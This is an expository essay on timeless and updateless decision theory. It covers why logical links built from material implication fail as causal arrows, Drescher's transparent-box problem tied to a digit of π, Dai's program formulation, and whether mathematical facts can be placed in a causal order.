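In the 2009 discussion of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the reader who asked why a graph with logical arrows would always be acyclic received a short answer. If the arrows are material implications, someone replied, then a loop A → B → C → A collapses into a single node. A truth table shows why:

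| A | B | C | A ⇒ B | B ⇒ C | C ⇒ A | All three hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| true | true | false | yes | no | yes | no |
| true | false | true | no | yes | yes | no |
| true | false | false | no | yes | yes | no |
| false | true | true | yes | yes | no | no |
| false | true | false | yes | no | yes | no |
| false | false | true | yes | yes | no | no |
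| false | false | false | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The three implications are all true only in the first and last rows, where A, B and C have the same truth value. The statements in a longer loop must also share a truth value for all the implications to be true, because if any statement is true, the next must be true as well, and so on around the loop.

So a loop made entirely of implications can't produce a contradiction, because "all true" and "all false" both satisfy it. The modeller can also replace the loop with one node without losing any information about truth values.

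The answer applies if the arrows are implications, but nobody in the exchange argued that they are. The reader replied that the worrying case was a loop with both physical and logical arrows. Collapsing also does not determine whether the merged node is true or false, so its probability still has to come from elsewhere. And implications connect statements, while a logical node such as O_P holds a number. To use implications, the inspector would have to split O_P into one statement for each possible product.

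### A loop that exists only in the notation

In another forum exchange, a participant summed up a decision rule as P ⇔ (Q ⇔ P), where P stands for the decider's own act and Q for the other party's. The symbol ⇔ denotes material equivalence, which is true when both sides have the same truth value. The participant was trying to describe a person who responds to how the other party responds to them.

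A reader asked how to draw this as a causal graph. If each ⇔ stands for causal arrows, then P and Q seem to point at each other, forming a two-node loop. P also shouldn't have any incoming arrows, since the decider is choosing P.

Working out the formula removes the loop:

| P | Q | Q ⇔ P | P ⇔ (Q ⇔ P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | false | true |
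| false | false | true | false |

The last column matches the column for Q. Algebra gives the same result, because the order and grouping of a chain of equivalences do not matter. The formula is therefore equivalent to Q ⇔ (P ⇔ P), which reduces to Q because P ⇔ P is always true. Without P, Q has nothing to form a loop with.

The participant who proposed the formula accepted the equivalence but called the formula a "lossy description" of the rule. Responding to another person's disposition differs from determining what that person does, and the simplified formula no longer describes any response.

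Structural equations can describe one. Suppose two people each copy the other, with 1 for acting and 0 for not acting:

P = Q

Q = P

This loop is real. The intervention do(P = 1) replaces the first equation and keeps the second, so Q becomes 1. Similarly, do(Q = 0) replaces the second equation and keeps the first, so P becomes 0. Someone could even override both people and set P to 1 and Q to 0 at the same time.

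As equivalences, the two lines are the same statement, P ⇔ Q. But P ⇔ Q is also true if only the first person copies the second, if only the second copies the first, or if both copy a third person. These arrangements respond differently to interventions. In the first arrangement, for example, changing P has no effect on Q. An equivalence specifies which combinations of values can occur, but an intervention changes one mechanism at a time, so the modeller also needs to know which mechanism sets which variable.

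### Implication has no preferred direction

Yudkowsky made a similar point in the discussion below Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), a forum post about how one computation could depend on another. If earthquakes set off burglar alarms, he wrote, we can infer an alarm from an earthquake or an earthquake from an alarm, but only the earthquake is a cause. Classical logic has no such asymmetry. It has no preferred form among these three:

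- not A ⇒ B
- not B ⇒ A
- A or B

Each rules out only the case in which A and B are both false.

The inspector's friend gave her a statement of this kind when he told her that 678 × 987 is either 669186 or 669168. She could write this down as "if it isn't 669186, it is 669168", or the other way round, and she would have recorded the same tip. If she had to draw it as an arrow, the tip would give her no reason to choose one direction over the other, but the choice would matter. If the arrow runs from the first candidate to the second, making the first false makes the second true, while making the second false does not change the first. If the arrow runs the other way, the results are reversed.

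Material implication also works backwards, because A ⇒ B is equivalent to not B ⇒ not A, a rule called contraposition. If an earthquake always sets off the alarm, we can correctly infer from a silent alarm that there has been no earthquake. But cutting the alarm's wires does not prevent earthquakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in a structural model, the effects of intervening on a variable spread only to its descendants. Its account of causal models uses material implication only to build compound statements about the values of variables, not for the arrows.

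The participant with the P and Q formula gave an example of what goes wrong when someone follows arrows in both directions. An overturned truck or a careless paperclip maker could leave paperclips scattered on the ground, so someone who finds paperclips there might suspect that a truck has overturned. Now suppose we know that a careless paperclip maker has been at work. We would infer that there are paperclips on the ground, and then wrongly infer from the paperclips that a truck has probably overturned.

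The conclusion is absurd because the paperclip maker already explains the paperclips. In a causal graph, the truck and the paperclip maker both have arrows to the paperclips, which are a collider, so the paperclip maker's carelessness alone is no evidence about the truck. The reader objected that the rule "paperclips, so probably a truck" isn't true in this situation if it is meant as an implication that holds in every case. The objection is correct, but it also supports the view that these statements make sense as a description of causes and mislead anyone who chains them together as implications.

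### Every truth implies every other truth

A material implication also holds whenever its antecedent is false or its consequent is true, even if the two are unrelated. "If Paris is the capital of France, then Rome is the capital of Italy" is true, although moving the French government to Lyon would not change Italy's capital. "If Marseille is the capital of France, then everyone is immortal" is also true, because its antecedent is false.

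Probabilities don't help, because an implication can be very likely without there being any connection. The probability of A ⇒ B is

P(A ⇒ B) = 1 − P(A and not B)

Let A be "the envelope contains a 6" and B be "the Neptunian die shows a 6". These are independent, so the probability of A without B is 1/6 × 5/6 = 5/36, and the material implication from A to B has a probability of 31/36, or about 0.86. But the probability of B given A is only 1/6. Most of the 0.86 comes from cases in which the envelope doesn't contain a 6.

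This matters for decisions because an agent has to evaluate actions it won't take. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and already knows it will take the $10. "If I take the $5, I will get a million dollars" is then a true implication, because the antecedent is false. So is "if I take the $5, I will get nothing". An agent that used true implications to predict the consequences of its actions could justify any choice.

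If we draw an arrow for every true implication in a graph of mathematical statements, every statement has an arrow to every other statement, except that no truth has an arrow to a falsehood. With three truths and three falsehoods, the graph contains 21 of the 30 possible arrows between different statements.

The rule for collapsing loops then merges all the truths into one node, because they lie on loops with one another, and merges all the falsehoods into a second node for the same reason. However many statements the modeller started with, the graph ends up with two nodes and one arrow, from the falsehoods to the truths. "678 × 987 = 669186" shares a node with "7 is prime" and with every theorem of geometry, so an agent that intervened on it would change all of mathematics at once.

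Theorems still merge if an arrow requires the implication to be provable, not merely true. If B is a theorem, then so is A ⇒ B for any A, because a material implication holds whenever its consequent does. Any two theorems are therefore provably equivalent. Statements that the theory can neither prove nor refute may stay separate, but the results of computations that halt cannot, because ordinary arithmetic can prove them. Decision theorists want separate nodes for these results.

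The reader who had asked Yudkowsky about duplicate calculators raised this objection in the same discussion. The reader wrote that if entailment takes the place of causation, the graph is "highly cyclic" and, for most interesting theories, infinite, and saw no satisfactory way to define interventions on it. The collapse rule removes the cycles, but the graph it leaves has nothing worth intervening on.

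Another commenter there described what would happen if someone reversed a mathematical truth anyway. Mathematics is presumably consistent, so the reversal would produce a contradiction, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). The graph would therefore give no information about what would have been different.

### What a limited reasoner can infer

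These difficulties arise when someone draws an arrow for every implication that is true or provable, including those nobody has worked out. No real reasoner knows them all, so it is natural to count only the ones a limited reasoner can use. The reference article *Logical Uncertainty* shows why even pricing a bet requires some such restriction. Nobody knows whether the googolth digit of π is odd (a googol is a 1 followed by 100 zeros), so a bettor might give each answer a probability of one half. But one answer is false, and a false statement implies anything.

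For instance, the false answer implies that the bettor will win a million dollars. If she treats that implication as a prediction, the bet is worth at least 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 to her, even if the most it can pay is $10. Her mistake is to use an implication that she could find only by learning which answer is false, and then she would no longer give that answer a probability of one half.

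Mathematicians routinely reason from unproved statements without making this mistake. Yudkowsky's example is the Taniyama conjecture, a claim about a family of equations called elliptic curves. In 1986 Ken Ribet completed a proof that the conjecture implies Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. At the time nobody knew whether either was true. In the 1990s Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved enough of the conjecture to establish the theorem.

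Yudkowsky contrasts this with "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem". As a material implication, it is just as valid and much easier to prove. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by any whole number a gives a = 0. There are then no positive whole numbers, so none satisfy Fermat's equation. Nobody thinks this helps explain Fermat's equation.

Probability helps to explain the difference. If someone is certain that A ⇒ B, they must consider B at least as probable as A. A mathematician who accepted Ribet's proof and gave the Taniyama conjecture a probability of 0.9 therefore had to give Fermat's Last Theorem at least 0.9. Since 2 = 1 has probability zero, she can conclude from "2 = 1 ⇒ Fermat's Last Theorem" only that the theorem's probability is at least zero.

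Yudkowsky's definition of logical dependence, in an email that Drescher quotes, builds on the same idea. D depends on C if, in at least some cases, supposing various outputs of C lets us "infer new logical facts about D's logical output", where "new" is relative to what we know so far. In the "nice form", supposing any output of C that we don't know to be impossible lets us infer D's exact output. In messier cases, he suggests, we might have to use a probability distribution over D.

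Suppose, for example, that C is a calculation whose answer is either 17 or 18, and nobody has worked out which. If D is twice that answer, then supposing the answer is 17 makes D 34, and supposing it is 18 makes D 36. This is the nice form. If D is instead the answer plus an uncalculated digit of π, then supposing the answer is 17 leaves ten possible values for D, from 17 to 26, and supposing it is 18 leaves 18 to 27.

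This definition avoids the general collapse. It gives 2 = 1 no role because we already know it is impossible. It also no longer makes "7 is prime" and "678 × 987 = 669186" depend on each other just because both are true, since the inspector would learn nothing new about 7 by supposing a different product.

The definition still does not give the arrows a direction. In the example with the digit of π, supposing that C is 17 lets us infer that D is not 27. This is a new fact, so we had not already ruled out 27 for D. We can therefore also suppose that D is 27 and infer that C is not 17, which is a new fact about C. The same argument works for any two computations if the reasoner can use contraposition. So whenever D depends on C, C also depends on D, and the two form a loop.

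These loops also cannot always be collapsed into a single node. If D is 20, C could be 17 or 18, so the two computations are not equivalent and merging them would lose information. The structural equation for the same example, D = C + digit, does have a direction, which comes from how someone defined D, not from what a reasoner can infer.

Yudkowsky recognized the symmetry. He wrote that if the agent's computation C implies a particular decision somewhere else, the implication ought to run backwards too, except that the agent is presumably controlling C and not the other decision. This gives a direction to links between the agent's own node and other nodes, but not to a link between two facts that the agent isn't choosing.

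The inferential definition allows wrong inferences even at the agent's own node. One example, from *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, is the inference that if the agent picks action 6, that action must be worth at least 7. Deleting the arrows into the decision node prevents this only if the action's value is upstream of the decision. But under the inferential definition, the value also seems to depend on the decision, because supposing the decision lets the agent infer something new about the value. The modeller needs some other reason to leave out the arrow from the decision to the value.

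The links also change with the reasoner's knowledge. Once the inspector notices that 678 × 987 must end in 6, she has only one possible product left to suppose, and other computations no longer depend on the product. A logically omniscient reasoner would have no logical arrows at all, because she could learn nothing new from any supposition. This need not be a problem for Yudkowsky's account, in which logical nodes exist only because of what the modeller doesn't know. But whether the graph has a cycle may then depend on how much mathematics the modeller has done.

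Drescher's own objection was that the definition also counts links that a reasoner discovers by looking. In his example, the contents of a box connect the agent's choice to a distant digit of π, and an agent that follows the definition acts as though its choice could change the digit.

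## An observation that links two mathematical facts

Drescher's example starts from Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The small box always holds $1,000. To decide whether to put $1,000,000 in the large box, the predictor runs two computations:

- D is an infallible simulation of the agent. It returns "true" if the agent would take only the large box on seeing the money in it.
- E returns "true" if a certain digit of π is zero. The predictor picks the digit's position at random, and the agent learns the position, but it is so far along that the agent can only give E a probability of 0.1.

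The predictor fills the large box if exactly one of D and E is true. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or" (xor).

| | Digit is zero (E true) | Digit is not zero (E false) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would take only the large box (D true) | empty | full |
| Agent would take both boxes (D false) | full | empty |

The agent now sees $1,000,000 in the large box. It also badly wants E to be true. Let C be its decision computation. It reasons as follows:

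1. The box is full, so exactly one of D and E is true.
2. Suppose C returns "take only the large box". D simulates C perfectly, so D is true. Then E is false, and the digit is not zero.
3. Suppose C returns "take both". Then D is false, so E is true, and the digit is zero.

Each supposition gives an exact value for E, which the agent did not know before, so E depends on C by Yudkowsky's definition. An agent that follows timeless decision theory must then change E whenever it supposes a different output for C. If it wants badly enough for E to be true, it takes both boxes to make the digit zero.

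*A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* calls this the wrong decision, because nobody has any choice about the digits of π. An onlooker who sees a full box and then sees the agent take both can safely infer that the digit is zero. The agent's mistake is to treat the digit as a consequence of its choice.

One reader thought the problem was only one of wording. By the same definition, the reader wrote, the acidity of water "depends on" a litmus test, since we can infer the acidity from the result, and using the phrase that way does no harm. Drescher replied that "depends on" is a technical term. In the theory, it determines which nodes change along with the agent's choice, so a node that meets the definition by accident leads to a wrong decision.

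### Counting the winners

To show that taking both boxes is a mistake, Drescher imagines many trials, each with a different agent and a different digit. Suppose 1,000 of the agents would take only the large box on seeing it full, and another 1,000 would take both. About 100 agents in each group have a digit of zero, so an agent's disposition makes no difference to its digit. But the one-boxers get far more money, because about 900 of them find the large box full, compared with only about 100 of the two-boxers.

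Some readers were not persuaded. The 100 two-boxers who find a full box all have a digit of zero, so they get both the money and their wish. None of the 900 one-boxers who find a full box get their wish. An agent that already sees the money seems to be choosing which group to join, and the two-boxers are better off. Another reader imagined that the predictor flashes a green light when E is true, and asked why an agent that wants to see the light should guarantee that it stays off.

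Drescher answered that if the agent took both boxes, the large box would probably be empty, even though the agent can see that it is full. He acknowledged that the same dispute arises in the ordinary transparent-box problem, so his answer won't persuade anyone who rejects it there. A second reply, which doesn't rely on the first, is that the readers compare only agents who see a full box, which leaves out 900 two-boxers whose digit was not zero. The 100 who remain saw a full box because their digit was already zero, and taking both boxes did not make it zero.

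### The problem as a program

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, wrote the problem as a short computer program. He used the approach of his 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which treats the world as a program that calls the agent's decision algorithm, S, as a subroutine. S receives the agent's observations and returns an action. The agent chooses by working out how the whole program would run for each action S might return. People later called this approach updateless decision theory.

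Dai gave the agent's wish a price of $1 billion. His program then runs in four steps:

1. Compute E from the digit of π.
2. Compute D by predicting what S returns when its input is "box contains $1M".
3. If exactly one of D and E is true, fill the large box and call S with the input "box contains $1M". Otherwise, leave it empty and call S with the input "box is empty".
4. Pay the contents of whichever boxes S takes, plus $1 billion if E is true.

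When the large box is empty, S should obviously take both boxes and collect the $1,000. The remaining question is what it should do when the box is full:

| Action when the box is full | Digit is zero (probability 0.1) | Digit is not zero (probability 0.9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | $1,000,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,900,100 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,001,000 | $1,000 | $100,101,000 |

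In the top left cell the large box is empty, so the agent gets the $1,000 and the billion.

One-boxing earns $799,100 more on average. The billion adds $100,000,000 to both averages, so neither it nor a larger sum would affect the choice. An agent that thinks it controls the digit instead expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,001,001,000 from taking both.

Dai's agent avoids this mistake because it works out what depends on S without using its observation. If it started from the fact that the box is full, it would know that exactly one of D and E is true and could infer one from the other. Without that fact, E has no connection with S, because the step that computes the digit never calls S. The agent uses the observation only at the end, to look up the action its policy prescribes.

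### Keeping observation apart from proof

Yudkowsky agreed that Drescher had found an unfinished part of timeless decision theory, and he saw two ways to repair it. One was to find a causal order for all of mathematics, an account of which mathematical facts make which others true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat mathematical facts that the agent learned by observation differently from those it proved. The agent in Drescher's problem saw a full box, and it believes that the box's contents depend on D and E. It inferred from this, without proving it, that exactly one of D and E is true.

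The distinction matters because XOR is symmetrical: any two of D, E and "D xor E" determine the third. If the agent files "D xor E" with its other mathematical knowledge and then supposes a different D, it has to change one of the other two, and it has no logical reason to change "D xor E" and keep E. Yudkowsky felt that E should stay the same, but he admitted that all three are equally constant, and that changing any of them makes the model equally inconsistent.

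He therefore proposed a rule for drawing the graph. When a computation finishes and has a physical effect, the modeller gives that effect a physical node, and whatever combines with the result later descends from the physical node. In Drescher's problem, let A be the agent's action, R the prediction that the simulator produces, Z the result that the digit module produces, and B the contents of the large box. The arrows are:

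C → A

C → D → R → B

E → Z → B

B is full if exactly one of R and Z is true. D has the same value as C because it simulates C, so the link between them is logical. All the other arrows end at physical nodes.

B is a collider on the path between D and E, so seeing the box makes D and E informative about each other. That is why the onlooker's bet is good. But no path along the arrows leads from C to E, so setting C cannot change E.

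Suppose the agent is a one-boxer and the digit is not zero. Then D is true, E is false and the box is full. Setting C to "take both" changes A to taking both boxes and makes D and R false. E and Z do not change. Neither R nor Z is now true, so B becomes empty. According to the graph, if the agent had taken both boxes, the digit would have been the same and the money would not have been there.

Drescher used this counterfactual in his answer to the readers. The agent can see that a box is full but has to suppose that it would have been empty. This is odd, but less odd than supposing a different digit of π.

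The graph doesn't specify which probability the agent should give E while it is still deciding. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. After it sees the full box, the probability that the digit is zero is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

which is what it was before. Leaving out the billion, which the choice no longer affects, one-boxing is worth $900,100 and two-boxing $101,000, so the agent one-boxes, as it does in Dai's program.

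But suppose the agent starts out 95% sure that it will take both boxes. Then the probability is

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.68

Now the agent believes that the digit is probably zero, and that if it is, one-boxing would have left the large box empty. One-boxing is worth about $322,000 and two-boxing about $680,000, so the agent takes both boxes, just as it expected. The graph stops the agent from trying to change π, but the agent can still reason its way to the worse policy unless it also sets aside what it has seen, as Dai's agent does. Drescher complained that Yudkowsky's proposals were not definite enough to predict what an agent would decide, which seems fair on this point.

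### Correlations that somebody found by checking

Yudkowsky noticed that his rule also handles a case he had not been thinking of. A trustworthy predictor tells an agent that the agent and Agent X will make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma. This may not be a reason to cooperate, even though it sounds like one, because Agent X may be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Perhaps the predictor simulated the agent, saw it defect, and noted that the two moves matched. Both moves then have arrows to the predictor's report in the graph. If the agent supposes that it cooperates, the report changes but Agent X's move stays the same.

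The result is different if somebody compares the programs of the agent and Agent X and proves, without running either one, that they must return the same output. The link is then purely logical, so the agent may suppose that if its own move changed, Agent X's would too. Yudkowsky's principle is that an agent controls something through a correlation only if the correlation arises without anyone first computing the agent's decision.

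Without a principle like this, an agent could appear to control almost anything. For example, someone who has simulated the agent and checked the price of fish can truthfully announce that either the agent will cooperate or fish is expensive today, but not both. The agent can then infer the price of fish from its own choice.

Some readers thought that the agent should cooperate with Agent X in any case. They argued that the predictor's report rules out the outcomes in which the two moves differ, and that mutual cooperation is the better of the outcomes that remain. In their view, once the agent knows that the moves match, it doesn't matter why. Another reader replied that if a predictor announced that your answer would match some digit of π, that wouldn't let you choose the digit. The two announcements have the same form, so anyone who accepts the argument for cooperating needs to explain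 why it fails for π. An agent that doesn't know what Agent X is may still have a reason to cooperate, because Agent X might be a copy of it.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent must pick red or green, and it hears that a simulation of it, given this same information, picked the wrong color and got shot. If it leans towards red, it deduces that green is right, but if it then switches to green, it deduces that red is right. The message connects the choice to the correct color just as the full box connects the choice to the digit. If the agent holds the correct color fixed, as the rule suggests, it has no reason to prefer either color. Drescher thought it might as well flip a coin. Yudkowsky was content to call the problem unsolvable, since a truthful message means the agent loses whatever it does.

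### Is a printout a proof or an observation?

Drescher doubted that anyone could separate what we learn by proof from what we learn by observation. Suppose someone feeds a conjecture to an automatic theorem prover, which prints out that the conjecture is true. This person has learned a mathematical fact through the computer's reasoning, but also by looking at a piece of paper. Drescher assumed that the printout had to count as proof, because a theory that ignored such results would make even worse errors.

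He then applied the same reasoning to the box. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe together amount to an algorithm. Suppose the predictor has simulated enough of this algorithm to establish that it leads to $1,000,000 in the box, and tells the agent so when explaining the game. The agent could then know without looking that the box is full, as a mathematical fact about the algorithm. Drescher added that we could regard the universe as a computer that works out its own future, in which case every observation is a printout. Another participant similarly argued that if the agent knows the program that describes its whole situation, then facts about its past are logical facts about that program, and the distinction looks ad hoc.

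By the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky had reworded his rule, which partly answers this. The agent should now keep mathematical knowledge in the causal graph if it gained that knowledge by observing something that descends from its decision or from a logical implication of that decision. The agent no longer has to sort knowledge into proof and observation. A printout about an unrelated conjecture does not descend from the agent's decision, so the agent can use it freely as mathematics. The predictor had to simulate the agent to find out what would be in the box, so its briefing descends from the decision and stays in the graph, even if the agent's eyes are shut.

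However, the agent must now know what descends from its decision before it can apply the rule. Drescher had already warned that this would be circular, because the rule was supposed to help determine what depends on the decision. He also asked in what sense the box depends on C, since the original definition relates only one computation to another. Yudkowsky replied that the link from the decision to its physical result might differ from the link between that result and the box, but he knew of no reason to treat them differently. He regarded both as directional causal links.

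This is good enough for Drescher's problem, because the story includes the simulation. It is little help to an agent that has to discover which parts of the world compute its choice. Yudkowsky called his first version of the rule "a bit ad-hoc" and could only hope that the final version was a special case of something more elegant.

### A game where the agent needs the clue

A reader suggested a stricter repair, which bans any inference from a logical fact to a physical fact and on to another logical fact. The agent in Drescher's problem makes this kind of inference when it reasons from its own output to the money and from the money to π. Under the ban, the agent would first use proofs alone to find which computations its output determines. It would then put those computations in the graph and trace the physical effects forward.

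Another participant replied with a game that seems to require the banned inference. The agent picks a box numbered 0, 1 or 2, and its choice is C. A hidden computation, E, also has the value 0, 1 or 2, and D is a perfect prediction of C. Both rules of the game use remainders after division by 3:

payout = 10 to the power of ((E + C) mod 3)

number on the display = (E − D) mod 3

The agent can therefore win 1, 10 or 100. Suppose that the display shows 0, which means that E and D are equal. Since D equals C, the possibilities are:

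| Box the agent picks | Value of E | Payout | Best box for that value of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

Box 1 is the only choice the agent won't regret once it works out E. By the same reasoning, it should pick box 2 if the display shows 1, and box 0 if the display shows 2. It then always wins 100. But this reasoning goes from the agent's choice, through the display, to E. If the ban prevents the agent from inferring anything about E, all three boxes look equally good, and a random pick wins 37 on average.

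The ban fails in this game for an agent that evaluates single actions. An agent that evaluates policies can do better with the policy of picking the number after the one displayed, with 0 coming after 2. If E is 0, the display shows 1 and the agent picks 2. If E is 1, the display shows 0 and the agent picks 1. If E is 2, the display shows 2 and the agent picks 0. The payout is 100 in all three cases. The agent can find this policy by holding E fixed at each of its three values in turn, so it never has to infer E from the display.

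The game is also flawed because its rules don't determine what some agents would see. When someone asked which display the predicted agent sees, the game's inventor answered that it sees the same one as the real agent, and that every value of E allows a consistent display. That second claim holds for the winning policy but not for every policy. Suppose an agent picks box 0 on seeing 0, box 2 on seeing 1 and box 1 on seeing 2. If E is 0, all three displays are consistent with its behavior, and if E is 1 or 2, none are.

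### Does Dai's program assume the answer?

Dai's program gives the right decision without any rule about proof and observation, but Drescher suspected that it assumes the answer. The program uses S both in the prediction and in the agent's choice, so if S returns something different in one place, it does so in the other too. Writing S twice therefore has the same effect as drawing the logical link between C and D, and Drescher wanted to know what justifies it.

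He wrote a rival program to illustrate this, using the ordinary transparent-box problem without the digit or the billion. Its predictor uses S1, a fixed piece of code that in fact gives the same answers as S. When the agent supposes that S returns something else, S1 does not change. The contents of the large box then do not depend on the agent's choice, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

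The two programs describe the same physical events and give the same payout for whatever the agent actually does. They differ only in what would have happened if the agent had done something else, which is what causal decision theorists and their opponents disagree about in Newcomb's problem. Drescher argued that a decision theory is supposed to settle that question, so it should not start from a program that already assumes an answer. He thought Dai's program was the correct one, but that someone still had to explain why.

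Dai replied that S is a constant, namely the agent's own code, and not a variable that the modeller can put wherever he likes. A real agent would consider all possible world programs, rather than start from one written for it, and use its memories and observations to work out which of them call S with those inputs. In a puzzle, we assume that the predictor has given the agent good enough evidence to trust the description of the game.

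Another participant defended Dai, saying that the program is part of the problem, not its solution. The participant argued that if two programs both seem to fit a description but give different outputs for the same inputs, the description must be incomplete. Drescher answered that the description gives all the physical facts and omits only the counterfactual consequences. The participant then argued that if S can differ from S1, the predictor has simulated somebody else, and if S must equal S1, which is already fixed, the agent has no decision left to make.

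This is a good reply when the predictor in the story runs the agent's own code. As with the calculators, two runs of the same code could differ only if somebody had tampered with one of them.

The replies are less helpful if the predictor uses different code that happens to give the same answers. *Towards a New Decision Theory* holds that the choice of S's output affects this code too, because the code is logically equivalent to S. To recognize such cases, the agent relies on what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which estimates the likely consequences of each output. This subroutine handles the hardest part of deciding what depends on S, but nobody has specified it. Dai assumes that the agent has one, and describes how to handle logical uncertainty as an open problem.

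Drescher also asked how the modeller decides which facts to give S as inputs and which to build into the program. Dai makes "box contains $1M" an input, so the agent ignores it when it works out what depends on S. If Dai had built the full box into the program as a background fact, exactly one of D and E would be true in every consistent run. The agent could then infer the digit from its own output again, and would take both boxes.

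## Whether mathematical facts can be put in a causal order

Before he settled on keeping observation separate from proof, Yudkowsky considered a more ambitious solution to Drescher's problem, which was to find a causal order for all of mathematics. An agent could then suppose that one mathematical fact was different and work out which others would change with it. For example, the order would show whether E or "D xor E" would change if D were different.

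In a later forum exchange, a participant admitted having once believed that Yudkowsky already had such a theory, and distinguished two kinds of graph. In the first, mathematical facts have arrows to other things but no parents in the model. The calculator graph is of this kind, because O_P has arrows to both screens and no parents. In the second, mathematical facts have other mathematical facts as parents and children, and an intervention can separate a fact in the middle of the graph from its parents.

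The second sort of graph is much more demanding. Long multiplication, for example, builds 678 × 987 from three smaller products:

678 × 7 = 4746

678 × 80 = 54240

678 × 900 = 610200

Suppose each of these smaller products has an arrow to their sum, 669186, which has an arrow to its own last digit. Someone who learned that the sum was 669168 would conclude that at least one of the smaller products was different too. But someone who intervenes to set the sum to 669168 leaves the smaller products unchanged and changes only the last digit, from 6 to 8. The direction of the arrows determines which facts stay the same under an intervention, so the modeller needs a reason for choosing it.

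### Entailment gives no order

An obvious suggestion is to draw an arrow from A to B whenever A entails B. The reader who asked about duplicate calculators objected that such a graph would be cyclic and infinite, and would have no satisfactory notion of intervention.

The cycles arise because mathematicians often prove that two claims entail each other. In plane geometry, given the other usual axioms, Euclid's parallel postulate entails that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees, and the claim about triangles entails the postulate. Mathematicians can take either one as an axiom and prove the other.

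The graph is infinite because each fact follows from infinitely many others. We can get 678 × 987 by adding 678 to 678 × 986, by subtracting 678 from 678 × 988, or by starting from any other multiple of 678. An endless series of coin tosses also needs an infinite graph, but each node in that graph has few parents and the series has a beginning.

Interventions are the hardest part. When the prankster fixed the Mongolian sum at 12, the modeller could delete the arrows into it because the prankster had overridden the usual mechanism. If she sets 678 × 987 to 669168, she can delete the arrow from 678 × 986 = 668508, but that fact still entails that 678 × 987 is 669186, so the contradiction remains.

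### Acyclic graphs are easy to get

One reader asked why a graph of mathematics would be acyclic, then suggested an answer. The reader proposed taking someone's probabilities for various mathematical sentences and applying Pearl's method for building a graph from a probability distribution.

This always works for a finite set of sentences. The modeller lists them in some order and draws arrows into each one from a smallest set of earlier sentences that makes the other earlier sentences irrelevant to it. Every arrow runs from an earlier sentence to a later one, so the graph has no cycles.

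However, the modeller has to supply the order. Ten sentences have 3,628,800 possible orders, and every one yields an acyclic graph that fits the probabilities.

Two sentences are enough to show why this matters. Suppose A and B each have probability 0.5, and they have the same truth value with probability 0.9:

| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| A true | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| A false | 0.05 | 0.45 |

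If the modeller lists A first, she gets A → B, with P(A) = 0.5 and P(B | A) = 0.9. If she lists B first, she gets B → A, with P(B) = 0.5 and P(A | B) = 0.9. Both graphs give exactly the probabilities in the table, but they disagree about interventions:

- With A → B, P(B | do(A = true)) = 0.9.
- With B → A, the intervention deletes the only arrow, so P(B | do(A = true)) = 0.5.

Suppose an agent wins $100 if B is true. Making A true instead of false is worth $80 to the agent according to the first graph and nothing according to the second. The agent's probabilities are the same in both graphs, so they cannot determine which value is correct.

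With three or more variables, the independences sometimes do reveal a direction. If two variables are independent but become dependent once a third is known, the third is probably a collider. But this test can fail for mathematical facts. Change Drescher's problem so that E says the digit of π is odd, and suppose that D and E are independent and each have probability 0.5. Let X be "D xor E". Any two of the three are then independent, and any two determine the third, so any of them could be the collider:

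| Graph | What changes if we set D to its opposite |
|---|---|
| D → X ← E | X |
| D → E ← X | E |
| E → D ← X | neither |

The usual algorithms for discovering causes assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph. Deterministic relations like this one tend to violate that assumption.

Whether causation consists in probabilities is disputed even for physical causes. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, argues that probabilistic theories of causation cannot satisfactorily explain why the methods of causal inference succeed. Scientists who are unsure which way an arrow runs between physical variables can at least try an experiment, which is impossible when the variables are sentences of arithmetic.

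### The order of computation

Computations have their own order, since later steps use the results of earlier ones. The participant who distinguished the two sorts of graph gave an example in which physicists in 2100 discover that the universe is a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its own present state and those of its neighbors. The automaton is a mathematical object, but it has a natural causal graph, with arrows from the cells at one time to the cells at the next.

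The participant thought that if someone reasoned about the automaton under uncertainty, her probabilities would already fit such a graph, so causality might need no special treatment. Another participant objected that a chain a → b → c and its reverse encode the same probabilities.

The first participant then imagined an experiment on a two-dimensional slice of the automaton, surrounded by empty cells. The experimenters reach in through the third dimension to change a cell in the slice. A modeller can predict the result with ordinary conditional probability, given the automaton's rules and the fact that the apparatus reached in. She does not need a do-operation because the change is another event in the larger automaton. This is a good answer for the slice, but arithmetic has no third dimension from which someone could reach in and change a product.

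We could still treat the steps of a calculation as a graph and overwrite one of them. If we replace 669186 with 669168 in a calculator's memory, the remaining steps use the new number. This causes no logical explosion, because the calculator doesn't check the new number against the smaller products or derive all the consequences of the mismatch.

But this order depends on the program. A calculator that subtracts 8,814 from 678,000 never computes 678 × 80. A program that divides 669,186 by 987 to get 678 uses the product as an input, so the arrow runs from the product to 678 instead of the reverse.

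Overwriting a number in the Mongolian calculator also has no effect on the calculator on Neptune, so it does not intervene on the logical node that the two machines share.

### Grounding

Philosophers say that one fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first. This dependence, called grounding, does not come from anyone's method of calculation. For example, the statement "Socrates exists" is true because Socrates exists, and not the other way round. Entailment does not capture this asymmetry, because each fact entails the other.

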